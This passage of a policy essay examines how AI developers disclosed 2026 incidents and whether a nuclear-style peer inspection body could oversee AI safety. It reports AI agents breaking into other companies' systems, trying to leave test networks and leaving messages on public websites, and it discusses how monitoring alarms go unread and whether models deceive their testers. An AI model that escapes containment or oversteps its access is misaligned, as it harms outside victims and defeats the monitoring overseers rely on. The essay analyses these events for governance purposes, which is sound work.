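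Anthropic says it is setting up its own regular process, with criteria for what it will report and when. Readers could begin to compare the two companies if both used the same definitions, though the one with better monitoring would probably have more to report.

### What followed for the companies that disclosed

If there is a first-discloser penalty, OpenAI should have borne it, because from July 21 to July 30 it was the only developer known to have let its agents break into another company. Forlini reported the calls for more information on July 24. Hugging Face's chief executive asked for the details of the attack and for $100 million in computing power to help build defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. But these were demands from a victim and its allies for repair and explanation, and OpenAI would have faced many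 of them even if every rival had disclosed on the same day.

Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing, but its own announcement also listed how its incidents differed. Anthropic had found them itself, its models had used an open path, and its newest model had stopped. A company that discloses later has the small advantage of choosing the comparison. Anthropic gave up part of that advantage in September, when it judged its models' behavior more harshly.

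Congress directed its first questions to the companies that had disclosed incidents. The Center for AI Safety's August newsletter lists a letter from many members of Congress to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and one from Senator Bernie Sanders asking them and Meta's chief executive to pause AI development. Representative Greg Casar asked for hearings with the companies' leaders. Blunt Rochester sent Meta 18 questions, including whether it had left other incidents undisclosed and why. The newsletter mentions no letter to Google, whose break-ins were not yet public.

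This is the clearest sign of a penalty, and Google's silence seems to have spared it some of the attention for several weeks. The letters may have been expensive to answer, since Blunt Rochester asked for complete records of the test runs, but the cost is modest for companies of this size. The political reaction also included a bill, introduced by two representatives, that would require all covered developers to be able to slow or shut down their systems, whether or not they had disclosed an incident.

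Google was criticized once the story came out. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) noted that the company had been one of the only AI developers that had not disclosed a lapse. The early economic models predict that a company in that position, whose rivals had used the same contractor, would speak up, but Google waited for a newspaper to call. It may have judged that few customers would make the connection.

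No public figures show that any of the four companies lost customers because it disclosed. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in July, so an event study of their announcements is impossible. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are listed, but a fall of 1 percent or less, about what studies find after ordinary data breaches at large companies, would be hard to separate from the effects of other news. OpenAI did delay its Astra model and put its largest planned training run on hold, at what it called significant cost. It attributes these steps to the incident and to Astra's hacking abilities, which would have been the same safety reasons to take them if it had kept the breach secret.

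The developers also appear to have done little to take advantage of one another. In September Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive endorsed the idea. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed a joint letter on cyberdefense on September 17, the day before Google confirmed its own break-ins. Customers had little reason to switch anyway, because by August 5 two of the obvious alternatives to OpenAI had the same kind of problem.

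OpenAI went on disclosing incidents after July, which suggests that its first announcement had not hurt it badly. Its executives may also have concluded that staying silent had become risky. Insiders had talked to reporters about Meta, researchers were finding agents' messages on public websites, and victims had begun to exchange information with developers. By September, a developer could reasonably have estimated that any break-in with an outside victim had a more than one-half chance of being discovered, the threshold in the earlier five-firm example. The chance of discovery for a near miss on the developer's own network had probably changed much less.

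## The argument from nuclear power to AI

In the summer of 2026, AI developers learned from a rival's announcement, a contractor and newspaper reporters that they had a fault in common. Several writers have since proposed that the developers set up a body modeled on INPO to look for such faults. David Victor, a professor of public policy at UC San Diego who sits on INPO's independent advisory board, made the case in the Los Angeles Times in September. Akhil Bhardwaj makes a similar argument in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October article for Live Science.

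Researchers had been comparing the two industries for some time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this work and describes the research on domestic safety rules as "quite optimistic" that AI regulators can build on nuclear precedents.

### The case for an INPO for AI

Victor begins with shared fate, which gave nuclear utilities a reason to inspect one another after Three Mile Island. He thinks the leading AI companies are now in a similar position.

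Bhardwaj also calls the largest AI companies hostages of one another, but he adds a second meaning. If one company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow, or may treat its release of a dangerous model as permission to release their own. Nuclear utilities had little of this problem, because a careless plant in Ohio did not force a plant in Georgia to cut corners. Peer inspection can reduce the risk that one member's accident discredits the rest, but it does much less about a race. The companies could end a race only by agreeing on a pace, which would raise the antitrust problems described earlier.

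Victor also stresses that inspectors need expertise. The nuclear industry supplied its own best engineers as inspectors, and he warns that review by people who do not know what they are looking for "can be worse than nothing".

Victor most admires INPO for separating learning from punishment. If an engineer at an AI company has to explain that nobody read the security alarms for nine days, a visitor who can only advise will learn more than one who can fine the company, because the engineer has less to fear and is less likely to want lawyers in the room. INPO can stick to advising because the NRC does the punishing. Victor thinks AI executives who call for regulation mostly have in mind regulation that promotes learning, and that some companies, and apparently the Trump administration, resist all regulation because they fear punishment.

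The nuclear comparison can also support stricter government control. In *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Chen (2026) reports that OpenAI's former safety lead wants "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before developers release frontier models. The US nuclear industry has both a strict regulator and a private institute, so a proposal to copy only the institute leaves out the regulator.

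### Seven conditions

The table shows seven circumstances that probably helped INPO develop, whether AI companies share them, and who could supply those that are missing.

| Condition | US nuclear power | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members do not compete for the same customers | True of most utilities in 1979; less so since the plant sales of the late 1990s | False; customers choose among rival models by name | Nobody, though a contract can limit how rivals use reports |
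| A regulator can shut a member down | Yes, under the NRC's licensing power | Partly; the government has forced models offline without fixed criteria | The state |
| Insurers price the ratings | Yes, through the industry's mutual insurer | No; there are no peer ratings to price | The companies, with a law to stop members from leaving |
| Inspectors can see inside | Yes | Only as far as each developer allows | The companies |
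| Designs and failures are common to all | Largely | Partly; methods overlap, but designs are secret and change fast | The companies, for test networks and records |
| Few enough firms must join | Yes; every operator joined | A handful lead, but newcomers and foreign developers matter | The companies for the leaders, the state for the rest |
| The hazard stays on site | Mostly | Not after model weights leak or an agent gets out | Nobody fully; security rules help |

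### Competition for customers

In 1979 most nuclear utilities were regulated local monopolies with few secrets to protect, so they could tell one another about a faulty pump with little competitive harm.

When an AI developer shares an incident report, its competitors read it. In the earlier example of five firms, a report cost its author 2 on average, mostly because it might leak, and reporting was worthwhile only if the pool caught more than 12.5 percent of silent members. Now suppose each of the four rivals can use the report to take business worth 1 from the author. They might learn about its training methods, or launch a product earlier because they see that its next model is in trouble. The cost of reporting rises to 6, and the pool must catch more than 37.5 percent of silent members. If the firms are instead local monopolies, and publicity would cost the author only 2 rather than 10,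 the cost of reporting falls to 1.2 and the pool must catch more than 7.5 percent.

Better secrecy does not solve this problem, because the other members do the damage. Even if reports never leaked, a firm that files one would still lose 5, and the pool would have to catch more than 31 percent of silent firms. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets members use reports only for safety purposes, which is meant to reduce the loss, but this rule is hard to enforce.

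Competition among AI developers is intense. OpenAI recently cut the price of one of its models by 80 percent despite losing $26 billion in 2025, according to the antitrust writer Matt Stoller in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), an essay nuclear-news reposted from The Lever. Even City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation*, which supports self-regulation, calls rivals' reluctance to work together the biggest hurdle, since AI companies are "wired for competition, not collaboration".

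Two cases suggest that this condition is not decisive. US nuclear plants kept up their safety record after half of them were sold to companies that compete on price. This is the weaker case, because a plant that sells power into a common grid does not lose buyers when its reputation suffers. Airlines compete for passengers who know which airline they are flying, and they still share flight data and error reports. In an interview for KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, Victor explained that airlines realized people had to trust any commercial flight, whoever operated it. But airlines also have a strong government regulator and public accident investigations, so they could hide fewer serious failures anyway.

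The nuclear industry is now running into the same difficulty. Camacho (2026), *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several startups building new kinds of reactor are reluctant to join INPO. Only one of nine such companies has joined, according to Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups*. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told E&E News that, as businesses, they will question any expense that does not add to their profits. These companies have rival designs and need to impress investors, which makes them more like AI developers than like the utilities of 1979. Some may also think it is too early to join a body for plant operators because they do not yet operate a plant.

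### Regulators and insurers

Peach Bottom is strong evidence that INPO needs a regulator even when a chief executive is involved. INPO took its complaints to the plant's chief executive from the start, but the problems continued until the NRC closed the plant. Some admirers of INPO think it hardly needs a regulator. When people proposed a similar body for oil companies after the Deepwater Horizon spill, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010) credited INPO's success to active chief executives and a critical but private review, rather than to federal authority or costly penalties. Michael Morris, whose company owned a nuclear plant, said that "CEO involvement is the key".

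Victor takes the government's role more seriously. He told KPBS that in almost all the successful cases of self-regulation, a government stood ready to step in. One of his examples is the power grid. After a huge blackout in the Northeast, electricity companies set their own reliability rules to avoid more burdensome ones from Washington. They followed those rules voluntarily for almost four decades, until another blackout in 2003 led Congress to make them compulsory.

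It is unclear whether the US government would step in against an AI developer, though it has done so at least once. Hersman (2026) reports in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that the government forced Anthropic to take down two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 12, 2026, and let them return on June 30. Anthropic disputed the decision, calling the trigger a narrow jailbreak. Hersman blames a lack of standard processes and describes government and industry as making up the rules in the moment. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* says that when the White House made a request to Anthropic over the deployment of Mythos, the government had no specific authority to block a model, and Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request.

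Such an unpredictable power does not help a peer body the way the NRC helps INPO. A utility that scored badly with INPO could expect trouble from the NRC, so improving its rating also reduced its risk of a shutdown. If officials block models on unpublished criteria, doing well in a peer review does not reduce an AI developer's risk of being blocked. The June case could also discourage sharing. Jailbreaks are one of the main things members share through the Frontier Model Forum, and a company that has seen the government withdraw a model over a jailbreak may hesitate to describe jailbreaks of its own models in writing.

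Insurance could substitute for some of this pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that many frontier AI risks are collective, because a rare, highly publicized disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation. It treats INPO's link to the mutual insurer NEIL as a promising precedent. AI developers could create a mutual insurer that charges members according to their inspection results. But members could leave, either because a good record got them cheaper cover elsewhere or because a bad one made them want to avoid inspections.

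If Devanney is right about insurers, INPO membership is voluntary only in a limited sense, because a nuclear owner needs insurance to keep its license and INPO membership to get the insurance.

### Access, common failures and escape

INPO learns about plants from operating data as well as visits. In ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, describes collecting data that range from the performance of single components to a plant's monthly power output. The owner of a three-unit station can compare its units with each other and with the rest of the industry. Between visits, INPO's staff can see from the data when a plant's performance is declining.

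No outside body has comparable data on AI developers. The nearest equivalents would be the number of times AI agents tried to leave a test network, the share of alarms that staff read within a day, and how long the company took to close each gap. A developer could share these figures without revealing how it trains its models, but a company with weak monitoring would look better because it would detect fewer attempts.

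An organization like INPO works best when its members make the same mistakes. Nearly all US reactors belong to one of two types, and a lesson about a valve can stay useful for 40 years. AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so a report on one model's odd behavior may soon be out of date. Lessons about containment last longer because they depend less on the model. For example, a visiting peer reviewer could have found the open connection in Irregular's test networks without knowing anything about the models.

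Victor made a related distinction on KPBS between the risks of operating a technology and the risks of inventing it, such as a genetically engineered organism escaping a laboratory. He said that the nuclear experience is mostly about operation and that AI will have to look to other industries for ways to govern invention. An AI INPO could therefore check test networks, permissions and alarms with some confidence. It would have much less basis for judging whether a model still in training will deceive its testers, since no member has decades of experience with that.

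A damaged reactor also stays where it is and can't be copied, although its fallout can spread. Model weights are files, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that they are easier to hide than nuclear equipment. If a thief copies the weights, or a company publishes them, no inspection or shutdown at the original developer will recover them. The government's order in June worked because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. A peer body could achieve something similar only for models that companies host themselves, and would need to emphasize preventing theft more than INPO does.

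### How many companies must join

Victor thinks it helps that a few firms control most of the frontier market, so he would start with the large companies working in the United States and expand from there. On KPBS he described Anthropic and perhaps OpenAI as more enthusiastic about the idea than Microsoft and Meta. He also warned in his article that any scheme is vulnerable to firms that refuse or stall, and that waiting could make the task harder because new developers may reach the frontier, in China and elsewhere.

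The nuclear industry needed every plant owner to join, but it is less obvious which AI companies must. A small firm that runs another company's model has little to teach about training, but its agents could still cause an accident that turns the public against the industry. Every reactor owner needs a federal license, which officials can use to require good conduct, but US law requires no such license to train a model.

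### Embedded evaluators in place of peers

The largest practical obstacle to an AI version of INPO is staffing. INPO borrows many of its inspectors from other utilities. With only a handful of frontier developers, nearly every borrowed expert would come from a direct competitor and would see methods that took the host company years to develop. Victor concedes that few firms will want to part with key employees or intellectual property. He proposes hiring engineers who worry about AI safety and paying them well enough to stay. This would avoid conflicts of interest, but permanent inspectors might fall behind the technology, whereas INPO's borrowed staff keep up with it by returning to work at their own plants.

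Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different solution in September. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company to make sure it understands the risks of its models. Victor compares their function to INPO's, but says the plan lacks "needed independence".

Amodei's embedded evaluators more closely resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, who work at a plant every day and can see things that visitors miss, as the contractors at Peach Bottom did. An evaluator could learn in the first week that nobody reads the alarms on Sundays. But NRC inspectors work for the government, while Amodei's evaluators would depend on the company for access and perhaps for pay. They would also know only one company, so they could not recognize a problem as common or take a solution to another developer.

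Contract terms could reduce both weaknesses. One organization could place staff at several developers and compare what they find, much as Irregular learned that its clients had the same fault. The companies could pay into a common fund so that no client could punish a critical evaluator by withholding a fee. A fixed term, and a right to report serious findings to the board and to a named authority, would make it easier for evaluators to raise concerns. The organization would still need strict rules on what its staff could tell other members, because without them a developer might fear its evaluators almost as much as its rivals' engineers.

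### The critics of self-regulation

Stoller's objection goes beyond staffing and access. He argues that executives have stirred up panic about AI while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the companies are asking to set their own rules. He accepts that AI products are risky, perhaps existentially so, but thinks governments can manage the risks by applying ordinary law, such as negligence and criminal fraud, to the powerful people who build them. His essay predates Victor's article and does not discuss INPO, but an industry-run institute is an example of what he opposes.

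Victor's distinction between learning and punishment partly answers this. A negligence suit begins after someone is hurt, and the parties may settle without explaining the cause to anyone else. Such a suit would not have prompted Google to check its test networks in July. But under ordinary law, a court can hold a company liable for ignoring a warning if the court can find out about the warning. If a peer body kept its findings secret even from courts, it would weaken the legal remedy that Stoller prefers. A workable compromise would keep the inspectors' opinions private while leaving facts, logs and dates open to investigators, as US law does with much of the evidence from air accidents.

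Critics on the right worry more about competition. A September opinion article, Townhall's *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026), claims that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have nearly 90 percent of AI revenue and that approved auditors would add costs that large companies can absorb but startups can't. It argues that the large companies would in effect pay their own gatekeepers. nuclear-news' *Trump rejects AI giants' warnings of existential threat* (2026), a repost from the Russian outlet RT, quotes the White House adviser David Sacks accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He told companies that feared their own models to slow down without asking anyone's permission.

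Sacks is right that any company may slow down alone, but he overlooks the disadvantage of doing so while rivals continue. His point about cartels is stronger when members agree on release dates than when they inspect one another's alarms. Whether the charge about startups holds depends on how the body is designed. It could scale its fees and inspections to the size of a company's models, but the established members would write those rules, and outsiders would have good reason to check them.

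Some supporters of self-regulation think it cannot work alone. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) judged it likely to be insufficient for frontier models, but useful for building the infrastructure that formal regulation would need. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) says the White House accord that six companies signed on September 29 will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

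Under the accord, each company sets up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to develop standards, which Elon Musk described as "generally grading each other's homework", according to Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026). That description overstates the accord, which doesn't provide for peer inspection. Each company chooses its own auditor, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that nobody has to publish the results. At INPO the chief executives see one another's ratings, which is much of the reason a low one hurts, whereas under the accord neither the public nor the other companies would necessarily see a bad audit.

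### What companies can agree and what needs a state

The companies could sign a contract now that let evaluators into their offices, specified the records each must keep and gave every chief executive the others' results. They could also agree on common standards for test networks and require contractors to meet them. A refundable deposit would give members something to lose. But all of this depends on members choosing to stay, and a company with a serious failure to hide would have the strongest reason to leave.

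AI developers cannot give anyone the power to shut down a member of their group. A contract could let an arbitrator order a company to withdraw a model, but the company could pay damages instead, and an agreement among rivals to keep products off the market would risk an antitrust suit. Only a government can bind companies that never signed, require developers to carry insurance, or promise not to treat the exchange of safety reports as collusion.

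Expertise about weapons is another reason to involve officials. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, emphasizes knowledge of cybersecurity and of chemical, biological and nuclear defense, as well as secure computing facilities. An industry institute could hire some specialists in these fields, but much of what they know is classified.

One proposal would combine an industry body with government power. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, suggested in July that the United States copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models for review up to 30 days before release, and the White House has been considering a similar plan. Victor welcomed Hassabis's idea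 as pointing in the right direction. But FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry, so a body modeled closely on it would mix the two roles Victor wants to keep apart. That body could handle the tests before release, and a separate one could handle the exchange of failures, as in nuclear power.

For now, the closest thing to enforcement comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive the public. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that public promises such as the accord's may let the FTC punish a company that breaks them. The FTC is already investigating several AI companies, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and its chairman has warned against using safety to build an anticompetitive "moat". The risk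 of FTC action gives companies a reason to keep their published promises, but also a reason to promise little. It would not apply to the terms of a private peer review that the public never saw.
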